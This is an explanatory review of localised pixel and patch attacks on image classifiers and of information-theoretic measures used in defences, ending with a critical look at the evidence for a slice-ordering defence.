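# Training classifiers against localised pixel attacks with mutual information, entropy, KL divergence and norm measures

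## What is a localised pixel attack, and what do entropy, mutual information, KL divergence, PSNR and norms measure?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "ship" or "dog". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, and researchers have known since 2013 that a small, deliberate change to a picture can make such a network assign the wrong class. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In a localised pixel attack, the attacker changes only a few pixels, or one small region, but may give those pixels any colour.

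Such changes have rough physical equivalents. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein mention failing pixels and dirt on a windshield. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) point to stickers on road signs that could cause a self-driving car to make a mistake.

One defence against localised pixel attacks is to train the classifier so that a few pixels can no longer determine its output. Defences of this kind use entropy, mutual information, KL divergence, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and norms, which come from information theory and signal processing. Each of these terms refers to more than one calculation, and a result obtained with one may not hold for another.

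### How a classifier learns

A 32×32 colour image is a list of 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 1,024 pixels. On the usual scale, 0 is dark and 1 is fully bright. The network turns this list into one probability per class. The calculation depends on the network's weights, often millions of adjustable numbers, written together as θ.

Training means choosing θ to make a loss small. The loss is a number that grows as the probability of the correct class falls. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when the probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how a slight change in each weight would affect it. The program then changes every weight a little to lower the loss, and repeats this many times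 over the training images.

An attacker can use the same method in reverse, keeping the weights fixed and changing the image to increase the loss. The threat model defines what the attacker may do, especially which changes to the image are allowed.

### One pixel, N pixels and patches

A one-pixel attack changes one pixel, and an N-pixel attack changes at most N pixels anywhere in the image. The limit N is the pixel budget. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, wrote the attacker's problem as

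$$\max_{\delta}\; f_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_0\le d,$$

where x is the image, δ the change, f_adv the probability of some wrong class, and ‖δ‖₀ the number of pixels that differ. They set d to 1, and to 3 and 5 for comparison. Their method bred a population of 400 candidate changes over as many as 100 generations, each candidate consisting of a position and a colour, and needed nothing from the network except its output probabilities.

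Their results made the attack famous. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, in a version from the competition site Kaggle. Changing one pixel changed the answer for 68.7%, 71.7% and 63.5% of the images on three different networks. With three pixels, the rate on the first network rose to 86.5%. Trying pixels and colours at random succeeded on 49.7% of images for that network but only 15.6% for the most robust of the three, so damaging pixels are much more common in some networks than in others.

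These figures overstate the attack's success. The Kaggle images include blurred and rotated copies and some with stray bad pixels, and Su and colleagues also attacked images that the networks had already misclassified, taking the network's own answer as the true label. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, using only correctly classified images, success fell to 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4%. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) repeats the claim that one pixel fools the majority of CIFAR-10 images, which is true of the Kaggle set but not of the original test set. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack succeeded against the network AlexNet on 16% of a sample of 105 images. All four networks date from 2012 to 2014, so these rates are no guide to how often the attack would succeed against a current model.

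An adversarial patch is a contiguous region, like a sticker, that the attacker designs to change the prediction. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, give the formula

$$x' = (1-p)\odot x + p\odot\delta .$$

The mask p is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, and ⊙ multiplies entries one by one, so the attacker's pattern δ replaces the picture only inside the patch. Brown and colleagues optimised a single pattern over many photographs, placing it at random positions, sizes and angles, so that it would work on scenes the attacker had never seen. When they put a printed copy on a table beside a banana, the network VGG16 went from 97% confidence in "banana" to 99% in "toaster".

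For a given image and number of pixels, an attacker who can change pixels anywhere is at least as strong as one who must keep them together, because the first attacker can also choose a compact block. Patch attackers usually compensate by covering a larger area. Brown and colleagues observe that a patch that must work on every image also needs to be much larger than a change tailored to one image.

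In a dense attack, the attacker may alter every pixel, but only by a small amount. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between dark and fully bright. If each image is a point in 3,072-dimensional space, the dense attacker can move a short way in any direction, while the one-pixel attacker can move in only a few dimensions at a time but as far as the colour scale allows. Croce and Hein consider the dense model rather unrealistic. Most work on defence nevertheless concentrated on it for years, and Brown and colleagues warned that protecting against small perturbations alone was insufficient.

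### Norms and PSNR

A norm condenses the change δ into one number for its size. With i running over pixels and j over the three colour channels, the four in common use are

$$\|\delta\|_0=\#\{i:\delta_{ij}\neq 0\text{ for some }j\},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\sum_{i,j}|\delta_{ij}|,$$

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\delta_{ij}^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_{i,j}|\delta_{ij}| .$$

The ℓ0 norm counts changed pixels, ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance, and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. Croce and Hein, like Zhong and Liu, count a pixel as changed if any of its channels changes. Counting separate colour values instead can give a number up to three times as high. ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change leaves the count the same, but it is still called one.

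The changes allowed by an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit form a convex set, so a point halfway between two allowed changes is also allowed. Under an ℓ0 limit of one pixel, however, the point halfway between a change to pixel A and a change to pixel B is not allowed, because it changes both pixels. Zhong and Liu say this is why standard gradient methods, which take small steps and then return to the nearest allowed point, usually struggle to find strong localised attacks.

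PSNR comes from image compression, where engineers use it to report how much a compressed picture differs from the original. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between the values of two images, and puts it on a logarithmic scale in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}} .$$

MAX is the largest possible value, which is 1 on the scale used here. A higher PSNR means a smaller difference. The MSE is the squared ℓ2 norm divided by the number of values, so for a fixed image size, PSNR can be calculated from the ℓ2 norm and vice versa.

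Turning one black pixel white in a 32×32 colour image changes three of the image's 3,072 values, each by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A different attack on the same original image could change every value by 8/255.

| | One black pixel turned white | Every value changed by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | 1 | 1,024 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 96.4 |
| ℓ2 | 1.73 | 1.74 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.031 |
| PSNR | 30.1 dB | 30.1 dB |

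Although the two changes are very different, their ℓ2 norms and PSNR values are nearly equal, so neither measure can distinguish a localised attack from a dense one. The changes differ by a factor of 1,024 in ℓ0 and about 32 in both ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The white pixel is the larger change by ℓ∞, but the faint change everywhere is larger by ℓ0 and ℓ1.

*Immunizing Image Classifiers Against Localized Adversary Attacks* (Ghebrechristos and Alaghband, 2024) characterises localised attacks by the condition that the ℓ2 norm of the change is much smaller than that of the image, and adds that the changed pixels are few and lie in one region. Only the added condition separates localised attacks from dense ones. The ℓ2 condition also fits large patches badly. The paper's tests include patches of up to a quarter of the image, and covering a quarter of a mid-grey image with black and white pixels produces a change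 whose ℓ2 norm is half that of the image.

PSNR is also a weak measure of how visible a one-pixel attack is, although *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the metrics that good evaluations include. The largest possible change to one pixel is from black to white or the reverse, so no one-pixel attack on a 32×32 image can score below 30.1 dB. At 227×227, the size Su and colleagues used for AlexNet, the minimum is 47.1 dB. The minimum depends on the number of pixels in the image, and even an obvious white dot on a dark sky may score exactly that value.

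### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Where norms compare two images value by value, the information measures work on probability distributions. The entropy of a distribution P is its average uncertainty,

$$H(P)=-\sum_k P(k)\log P(k).$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A classifier that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has an output entropy of 3.32 bits, and one that is certain has an entropy of 0.

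KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k P(k)\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)} .$$

The KL divergence of P from Q, D(P‖Q), is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. McGill University's *Information Theory* interprets it as the additional information needed to encode samples from P with a code built for Q. The order of P and Q matters, sometimes drastically. Let P be the distribution of brightness in an all-black image of 1,024 pixels, and Q the distribution after an attacker has turned one pixel white. Then D(P‖Q) is 0.0014 bits, but D(Q‖P) is infinite because P gives white a probability of zero and Q does not. Programmers avoid the infinity by adding a small constant to every entry, but the result then depends on the constant.

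Cross-entropy, the training loss described above, ties the two quantities together:

$$H(P,Q)=-\sum_k P(k)\log Q(k)=H(P)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

Here P is the training target and Q is the network's output. An ordinary label puts all its probability on one class, so its entropy is zero and the loss equals the KL divergence from the label to the output. A soft label spreads probability over several classes, so its entropy is above zero, but changing the network's weights doesn't affect that entropy. Reducing cross-entropy with fixed labels therefore means reducing a KL divergence. Dive into Deep Learning's *Information Theory* cites cross-entropy loss as an example of what machine learning takes from information theory. A defence that "adds a KL term" to this loss adds a second comparison between distributions, and its effect depends on which two distributions the new term compares.

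Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}=H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y).$$

H(X,Y) is the joint entropy of X and Y. The middle expression is the KL divergence between their true joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. Mutual information is zero for independent variables and cannot exceed the smaller of the two entropies. A tile of uniform colour has zero entropy, so its mutual information with any other tile is zero, even if the two look similar.

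### Measures of the picture and measures of the network

All these formulas need distributions. A researcher can get them from a picture, by counting how often each brightness level occurs to make a histogram, or from a network, by taking the probabilities and internal features it produces.

| | Taken on pixels | Taken on outputs or internal features |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | variety of brightness levels in an image or region | how undecided the classifier is |
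| Mutual information | how well one region's brightness predicts another's | how much the features reveal about the image or the label |
| KL divergence | difference between two histograms | difference between two predictions, such as those for a clean and an attacked image |
| Norm | size of the change to the image | size of the weights, or of the shift in the features |
| PSNR | difference between two images | no common use |

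*Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) discards colour, sorts the grey values around each pixel into bins and computes the entropy of the bins. This is meant to help the attacker, since a region with varied texture hides changes better than a plain one. *PatchBlock* (2026), a defence against patches, computes an approximate mutual information between each region of an image and its neighbours, because a patch is expected to disturb the usual relation between them. Neither measure depends on how a classifier interprets the image.

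*Attack Agnostic Adversarial Defense via Visual Imperceptible Bound* (2020) instead uses the outputs of two networks. It keeps one fixed after ordinary training and trains the other so that its predictions for perturbed images have a small KL divergence from the fixed network's predictions for the clean images. Mutual information between an image and a network's features is harder to obtain, because a histogram with thousands of dimensions has too many bins to fill. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation* (2022) trains a separate network to estimate it and uses the estimate to train the classifier. The reported tests use ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, which make dense changes, so they don't show whether the method works against localised attacks.

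A histogram also discards position, so shuffling the pixels of a photograph does not change its entropy. If the dense change in the worked example raises every value by 8/255 and no value passes the top of the scale, each histogram shifts by eight levels and its entropy stays the same. One white pixel in an all-black image raises the entropy from 0 to 0.011 bits, on a scale that runs to 8. Pixel entropy therefore changes very little under the one-pixel attack and can stay the same under the dense one, while the entropy of the classifier's output may change a great deal under either.

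### What a measure can do during training

The simplest use of a measure is to put data in order. Ghebrechristos and Alaghband cut each image into equal slices, rank the slices by a chosen measure and stack them in that order before the network processes them. They order the images within each training batch in the same way, and an ordering of either kind is called a syllabus. Their measures include entropy, mutual information, KL divergence, PSNR and a maximum norm, all computed from pixel values or histograms. The measure is not part of the loss and affects the weights only through the order of the input.

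A penalty does enter the loss. The training program then minimises

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,M(\theta),$$

where M is the measured quantity and λ sets its price. If λ is too small the penalty has no effect, and if it is too large the network gives up accuracy to keep M low. For a penalty to work at all, M must depend on the weights. The entropy of an input image's histogram does not: it is the same number whatever θ is, its gradient with respect to θ is zero, and adding it to the loss would change nothing. This is why measures taken on pixels turn up in ordering and detection, while penalties use measures taken on outputs, features, gradients or the weights themselves. A paper that reports success with "mutual information" may mean either, and the two have little in common beyond the formula.

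A designer can also build a limit into the network, such as a layer that passes only a restricted amount of information, or one whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Such a limit holds for every input, including one chosen by an attacker, whereas a penalty only discourages large values on the training images and gives no guarantee for others. How much the limit helps still depends on whether it restricts the quantity the attacker exploits. For example, a layer that bounds its response to a given ℓ2 change lets the white pixel and the faint dense change in the worked example alter its output by almost the same amount.

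Norms are also used outside the classifier, to limit how much an attacker can change the image. "The model is robust in ℓ2" may therefore refer to the attack used in the test, while "ℓ2 regularisation" normally refers to a penalty on the weights.

### Accuracy with and without an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The figure means little without the attack's name and budget. Many papers report the attack's success rate instead. When that rate covers only images the model originally classified correctly, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times the share of attacks that failed. The first network Su and colleagues tested had a clean accuracy of roughly 86%, and the one-pixel attack succeeded on 22.6% of the correctly classified images in the original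 test set, so its robust accuracy was about 66%. Any such figure is an upper bound, because a better attack can lower it.

Adversarial training is the most direct way to raise robust accuracy. The program attacks each training image as it goes along and trains the network on the result. In the notation of Zhong and Liu, it seeks

$$\min_\theta \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\;\max_{\delta_i}\;L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i),$$

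with each δᵢ inside the attacker's budget. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum the training. Finding the true maximum is out of reach for a deep network, so in practice a short attack stands in for it; Zhong and Liu use 20 steps per batch. The cost is considerable, because every one of those steps requires another pass through the network.

Some defences appear to work only because the model's gradients mislead the attack, and another kind of search could still find damaging pixels. This is called gradient masking. Zhong and Liu introduced Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes as the current standard for evaluation. It runs two gradient-based attacks and one gradient-free random search within a fixed pixel budget, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

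Robustness to dense attacks carried over only slightly to attacks on a few pixels in Zhong and Liu's CIFAR-10 tests. With a budget of 20 pixels, about 2% of the image, sAA reduced an ordinarily trained network from 93.9% clean accuracy to 0.0% robust accuracy. Four publicly available models that other groups had adversarially trained against dense changes of up to 8/255 had clean accuracies between 84.6% and 92.4%, but their robust accuracies under sAA were between 5.3% and 6.7%.

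## How can ordering image slices by these measures make a classifier more robust?

Ghebrechristos and Alaghband designed their slice-ordering defence as a less demanding alternative to adversarial training. It trains a modified network on the sorted, stacked slices and needs neither attacked images nor knowledge of the attack. They report large gains against one-pixel and patch attacks.

Because the measures only rank inputs and never enter the loss as penalties, any robustness must come from the arrangement of the input, from the network that processes it, or from the way the loss counts errors. (Researchers can also combine an ordering with a mutual information penalty, but that is a different method.)

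### Cutting, scoring and stacking

Ghebrechristos and Alaghband use the term "volumisation" for converting an image into a stack of slices. Cutting a 32×32 colour image into 16×16 slices gives four slices of 256 pixels each. Stacked, they form a block 16 pixels high, 16 wide and 4 deep, which holds the same 3,072 numbers as the original image. The step can be reversed if there is a record of where each slice came from, but the block doesn't contain one.

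Entropy scores each slice individually. The other measures compare two slices, so the program needs a reference slice, which either the user chooses or the program picks as the "most salient". Another setting determines whether the slices are in ascending or descending order of score.

A grey image shows how much the order of the slices depends on the measure. Suppose it has only four brightness levels: black (0), dark grey (1/3), light grey (2/3) and white (1). Slice C is the reference, and the KL column gives the divergence of each slice's histogram from C's.

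| Slice | Content | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information with C (bits) | KL divergence from C (bits) | PSNR against C (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, top left | light grey throughout | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7.8 |
| B, top right | white in the top three quarters of its left half and the top quarter of its right half, otherwise light grey | 1 | 0.19 | 1 | 4.8 |
| C, bottom left | four equal vertical bands: black, dark grey, light grey, white | 2 | 2 | 0 | infinite |
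| D, bottom right | light grey in its left quarter, otherwise dark grey | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 6.0 |

Each measure gives C a different nearest neighbour. D is closest by mutual information, which pairs the pixels at matching positions, because its light quarter coincides exactly with C's black band. B is closest by KL divergence, which compares the histograms and ignores position. The plain slice A is closest by PSNR, which compares brightness pixel by pixel.

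Sorting the slices by ascending score gives the order A, D, B, C for entropy; A, B, D, C for mutual information; C, B, D, A for KL divergence; and B, D, A, C for PSNR. Ghebrechristos and Alaghband classify mutual information and PSNR as distances, although both increase as two slices become more alike. Ascending order therefore puts the slices most like the reference first under KL divergence and last under mutual information.

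The max norm is even less clear. The published formula is max(x₁, x₂), which literally means the largest value in either slice. Since C contains white, every slice in the example would score 1. If the formula is meant to give the largest difference between two slices, A and D still tie at 0.67, and the sorting program has to break the tie by a rule unrelated to the picture.

### Kernels that span the stack, and one loss per slice

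An ordinary convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. Each output is a weighted sum of the pixels under the kernel. Ghebrechristos and Alaghband replace every 3×3 kernel with a 3×3×Z kernel, where Z is the number of slices, and extend the other kernel sizes in the same way. In the example, one kernel covers a 3×3 window at the same position in all four slices, combining pixels that were 16 rows or columns apart in the original image. The larger kernels increase the number of weights in ResNet50 from 25.6 million to 74.2 million, and in EfficientNet-B0 from 5.3 million to 15.9 million.

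Such a kernel has separate weights for each depth, so it may be able to make use of the sorting. When slices are sorted by increasing entropy, the first position always holds the plainest slice and the last holds the busiest, wherever they were in the image. The weights for the last position can then specialise in textured objects. However, the network loses direct information about layout, such as the sky being above the ship.

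The final layers produce a separate set of class probabilities for each slice. Training compares each set with the label of the whole image and adds up the results:

$$\text{PAL}=\sum_{n=0}^{Z-1}L_p(y_n,y).$$

Here yₙ is the prediction for slice n, y is the true label and L_p is a standard classification loss. PAL stands for patch aggregate loss, where "patch" means a slice. Suppose the image shows a ship, and the four outputs give "ship" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. With cross-entropy, the four losses are 0.11, 0.22, 0.51 and 1.20, which sum to 2.04.

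The weakest output contributes well over half of that total. If the network averaged the four probabilities first, it would get 0.65 and a single loss of 0.43, and three good slices could make up for a poor one. Ghebrechristos and Alaghband argue that summing the losses makes the network learn robust features from every slice. If each slice can support the right answer, losing one should matter less.

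However, a slice of plain sky contains no ship, so its output can match the right label only if the network associates sky with ships or uses information from the other slices through the deep kernels.

The equations also give four sets of probabilities but no rule for combining them into one answer, and the choice of rule affects robustness. Suppose three outputs each give 0.6 to "ship" and 0.3 to "truck", while a corrupted fourth gives 0.01 to "ship" and 0.99 to "truck". A majority vote returns "ship". Averaging gives 0.45 for "ship" and 0.47 for "truck", so the single corrupted output changes the answer to "truck".

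### Where the ordering came from

Ordering slices began as a way to speed up training. Ghebrechristos and Alaghband (2018), in *Expediting Training Using Information Theory-Based Patch Ordering Algorithm*, cut images into slices, sorted them and reassembled them into a scrambled picture. They compared this to asking someone to check that a row of digits contains 0 to 9, which is quicker when the digits are in order. To sort by mutual information, the program started with the top-left slice, placed the most closely related slice next to it, then repeated the search with that slice as the new reference. The 2024 defence instead scores every slice against one fixed reference.

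Ordering slices by mutual information made an Inception network learn faster than any other ordering in tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on pictures of cats and dogs. Some of the other measures slowed learning. After 10,000 steps, all the orderings performed the same as ordinary training.

The next step was to order whole images within each training batch. A training program usually draws a small batch at random, calculates the losses and updates the weights. In *Optimizing Training using Information Theory-Based Curriculum Learning Factory* (2019), Ghebrechristos and Alaghband sorted each batch of 8 or 16 images by one measure to form a syllabus. The program could switch to another measure if the training loss was worse than in ordinary training after a set number of steps.

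The largest reported effect was on training loss. After 100,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a GoogleNet network had a loss of 0.163 with joint entropy as the measure, compared with 1.494 in ordinary training. The effect on test accuracy was mixed. A mutual information syllabus raised GoogleNet's accuracy from 52.8% to 61.5% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 43.3% to 35.8% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a VGG network reached 26.8% with the joint entropy syllabus and 32.3% without it.

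In a companion paper, *Information Theory-Based Curriculum Learning Factory to Optimize Training*, Ghebrechristos and Alaghband wrote that reordering slices could produce networks that tolerate adversarial attacks. The 2024 defence bases its ranking procedure on their *Deep curriculum learning optimization* (2020), where the gains again varied by network. On images of cats and dogs, a mutual information syllabus raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 from 88% to 95% but lowered that of VGG16 from 91% to 84%.

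The 2020 procedure also reverses the logic of the original chain. It promotes the image with the smallest score, treating a smaller score as a closer match. But lower mutual information means a weaker relation, so with this measure the procedure puts the least related images next to each other.

In the 2019 description, the program updates the weights once per batch, using the cumulative error. This error is a sum, which is the same in any order, so sorting the images within a batch cannot change the update, apart from rounding and implementation details. Any real difference between two training runs must therefore have another cause. Sorting would matter if the program updated the weights after every image, or if the ranking determined which images shared a batch.

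### Does the order of training images matter?

The batch syllabus borrows from curriculum learning, the idea that a network learns better if it is trained on easy examples first. Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, split a curriculum into a scoring function, which ranks the examples by difficulty, and a pacing function, which sets how many of the easiest ones are available at each stage. They measured difficulty by the confidence of a trained classifier, not by pixel statistics.

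On five classes of small mammals from CIFAR-100, networks trained with their curriculum learned faster and reached higher accuracy than networks trained the ordinary way, averaged over 50 repetitions. A curriculum with random scores did about as well as ordinary training, which suggests that the gain came from the difficulty scores. The benefit was smaller, though still significant, for a VGG-based network trained on all of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

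Their theory explains when a curriculum can help. For each training example Xᵢ they define a utility, e to the power of minus the loss, which is near 1 when the network does well on the example and near 0 when it does badly. If the curriculum draws example i with probability pᵢ, the expected utility is

$$\mathcal U_p(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\,e^{-L_\theta(X_i)}=\mathcal U(\theta)+\operatorname{Cov}[U_\theta,p].$$

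The first term on the right is the average utility under ordinary training. The covariance term is positive when the curriculum favours examples on which the network with weights θ does well. An ideal curriculum sets pᵢ in proportion to the utility of example i under the best possible weights. If the utilities vary about equally for all plausible weights, the best weights stay the best, and their lead over other weights is at least as large as before. The objective then rises more steeply towards the best weights during training.

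A syllabus that only rearranges a random batch leaves every image with the same probability of selection, 1/N. The covariance is then zero and the expected utility is unchanged, so Hacohen and Weinshall's theory does not support this kind of ordering.

Curricula that do control the pace may also achieve little. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 models. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they tested 180 pacing functions with easy examples first, hard examples first and a random order, running each combination three times. They also ran ordinary training 540 times, so that the curricula would not score higher merely because they had more runs. No ordering was significantly better than ordinary training, and the best average result on CIFAR-10 came from a random order.

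Easy-first curricula did help when training was very short (1,760 or 352 steps), though not at 17,600 steps. They also helped when some training labels were wrong, at every level tested from 20% to 80%. Faster early progress in Ghebrechristos and Alaghband's work would be consistent with the short-training result, but their syllabus has no pacing function to produce it.

Pixel statistics are a plausible but weak guide to an image's difficulty. Sadasivan and Dasgupta (2021), in *Statistical Measures For Defining Curriculum Scoring Function*, ranked images by the standard deviation of their pixel values, by entropy and by several norms, and added a pacing function. Ordering by standard deviation raised test accuracy by about one percentage point on average and worked better than entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while the norms gave no consistent gain. The best order also depended on the dataset,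 with low-variation images first working better for handwritten digits and high-variation images first working better for CIFAR-10. A curriculum that runs from simple to complex therefore cannot reliably use a low pixel score to identify the simple images.

### Does the order of slices matter?

Sorting slices differs from sorting a batch because a slice's position determines which weights apply to it. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (Kutscher, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of order on transformers and related networks, which process an image as a sequence of slices. A standard vision transformer compares every slice with every other and receives a learned marker for each slice's location. Its accuracy was the same in all six orders tested.

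Slice order affected the accuracy of networks that take shortcuts to handle long sequences. On ImageNet, reading the slices column by column instead of row by row raised Transformer-XL's accuracy by 1.92 percentage points, while a spiral order lowered it by 6.43. No single order was best for every network and dataset. Kutscher and colleagues also tested an information measure, how far a sequence of slices could be compressed, but it predicted good orders only weakly. Learning the order from the classification loss worked better, raising ImageNet accuracy by up to 3.01 points.

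A kernel with separate weights for each depth should also be sensitive to order, so sorting slices could plausibly affect the 2024 defence. But the results from Kutscher and colleagues do not show that sorting by content is a good choice. They used one order for all images at test time, so each place in the sequence always held the same part of the picture. The defence sorts each image separately, so the top-left corner may be first in one stack and last in the next. When Kutscher and colleagues gave Transformer-XL a new random order for every batch, its accuracy fell to 39.07%, 15.25 points below its accuracy with the spiral order. Sorting by content is more regular than random ordering, but it also loses the fixed link between a place in the sequence and a position in the image. Their tests measured accuracy on unmodified images, so they do not show whether any order improves robustness.

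The defence's component tests do not isolate the effect of sorting either. In Ghebrechristos and Alaghband's results, removing volumisation reduced accuracy under attack far more than removing the batch syllabus did. But removing volumisation also removes the sorting, the stack that the deep kernels span and the separate slice losses. A test with the slices stacked in a fixed order, left to right and top to bottom, would show whether the information measures contribute anything.

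### Can slicing contain a localised attack?

Ghebrechristos and Alaghband argue that a localised attack often falls within one slice, and that the arrangement reduces its effect on how the network interprets the whole image. But the deep kernels counteract this by mixing the slices. If an attacker changes one pixel in slice B, every kernel window that covers the pixel combines it with pixels from the other slices.

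How fast the change spreads depends on the padding, the blank layers added at the ends of the stack. The paper does not give padding values. Without padding, the first convolution would merge all four slices into one layer, leaving no separate slices to score. With enough padding to keep four layers, a kernel centred near one end misses part of the stack, but by the third convolution every position can depend on every slice. The tested networks are much deeper than that, so one corrupted slice can influence all four outputs.

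Training may still teach the network to rely mainly on the current slice, but the architecture does not enforce this. Kernels only one slice deep would confine the damage to one output, but they would also force the network to identify a ship from a slice of plain sky without using the other slices.

Sorting also lets an attacker disrupt the classifier by changing the order of the slices. Changing one pixel can shift the entropy of a 256-pixel slice by at most 0.037 bits, and only when all the other pixels have the same brightness. Changing a pixel from a brightness level shared by five pixels to an unused level adds 0.014 bits. These small shifts can reverse the order of two slices whose scores are close, which moves 512 pixels, half of the image, to positions where different weights apply.

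Changing a few more pixels can swap slices whose scores are further apart. In the worked example, B and D have entropies of 1 and 0.81 bits. If an attacker gives six of D's dark pixels six new grey levels, D's entropy rises to 1.02 bits and the two slices change places. With a comparison measure, an attack on the reference slice changes every score, and a conspicuous adversarial patch might make its slice the "most salient" and therefore the new reference. The network may tolerate some of these swaps, because ordinary variation between training images also changes the order, but sorting still allows a change to a few pixels to rearrange the input.

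Ghebrechristos and Alaghband acknowledge that the defence weakens when an attack is larger than a slice or spans several slices. Even a small attack can span several slices. Four separate pixels can each fall in a different slice, as can the four pixels of a 2×2 adversarial patch at the exact centre of a 32×32 image.

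## How strong is the evidence for the slice-ordering defence?

The evidence is weak, and all of it comes from the two researchers who designed the defence. *3D Convolution for Proactive Défense Against Localized Adversary Attacks* (Ghebrechristos and Alaghband, 2023), a conference paper, first reported the experiments, and their 2024 journal paper repeats them with additions. Both report large gains against one-pixel and patch attacks. But several of the figures contradict one another, and others disagree with other researchers' measurements on the same or similar networks.

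### The reported gains

Ghebrechristos and Alaghband adapted four networks (EfficientNet-B0, InceptionV3, ResNet50 and a version of VGG) and tested them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their N-pixel attacks changed 1 to 16 pixels. For the patch attacks, they made stickers of a toaster, a school bus, a lipstick and a pineapple, which covered up to a quarter of the image. They set the slice size to 16×16 pixels.

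The fullest results are for EfficientNet. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy in per cent was:

| Measure used for ordering | Clean | One-pixel attack | Toaster patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 96.3 | 91.3 | 61.6 |
| Entropy | 94 | 85 | 79 |
| PSNR | 89 | 83.6 | 52 |
| Max norm | 92 | 74 | 42 |
| KL divergence | 93 | 63 | 65 |
| Undefended | 99 | 43.2 | 44.3 |

Mutual information gave the best defence against the one-pixel attack and lowered clean accuracy by only 2.7 points. Against the patch attack, entropy beat mutual information by more than 17 points. PSNR lowered clean accuracy by ten points, and the network trained with the max norm did slightly worse against the patch attack than a network with no defence.

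On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, every measure beat the undefended network under both attacks, but the ranking of the measures changed. Under the one-pixel attack, entropy did best on CIFAR-100, with 74% against 32.5% for the undefended network, and mutual information did best on ImageNet, with 69% against 12.4%. The text of both versions nevertheless says mutual information had the best one-pixel result on all three datasets, although it came third on CIFAR-100.

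### Which part does the work?

Ghebrechristos and Alaghband tested which components of the method matter by training three of the networks with some of them removed, using mutual information as the measure. The results table and the text give different accuracies for one of these versions. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 under a one-pixel attack.

| Version | EfficientNet | VGG | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
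| Undefended | 44.3 | 35.9 | not given |
| Ordered batches, no slices | 56.8 | 38.1 | 12.3 |
| Slices, no ordered batches (results table) | 90.6 | 95.7 | 95.2 |
| Slices, no ordered batches (text) | 81.6 | 89.7 | 85.2 |
| Full method | 91.3 | 98.6 | 96.1 |

Ordering the batches achieves little without slices. With slices, it adds between 0.7 and 2.9 points according to the table, but between 8.9 and 10.9 according to the text. The journal paper describes the larger drop as evidence for curriculum learning. The mismatch was already in the conference paper and remained in the journal version.

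The smaller effect is easier to believe, because sorting the images within a batch should not change a once-per-batch update. Even a 2.9-point gap then needs another explanation, such as chance variation between training runs. Ghebrechristos and Alaghband report one figure per setting, without repeated runs or error margins, so readers cannot tell how large that variation is.

Slicing accounts for nearly all of the reported gain, but no version keeps the slices in their original order, so the results don't separate the effect of sorting from the rest. The only hint that sorting matters is the spread between measures. The five defended EfficientNets share an architecture, yet their one-pixel accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranges from 63% to 91.3%. Either slice order has a strong effect, or results vary by tens of points between training runs, in which case a single run is poor evidence for any measure.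 KL divergence came last of the five on CIFAR-10 but second on both other datasets, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation of why a particular measure should help.

### Do the figures fit other published results?

The slice-ordering paper's undefended CIFAR-10 results look plausible. It reports accuracy under attack of 43.2% for EfficientNet and 35.9% for VGG. Arvidsson, Al-Mashahedi and Boldt (2023) found similar figures in *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, where they attacked 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images on each of three older networks. Accuracy under attack was 28.8% for VGG16 and 44.3% and 47.2% for the other two.

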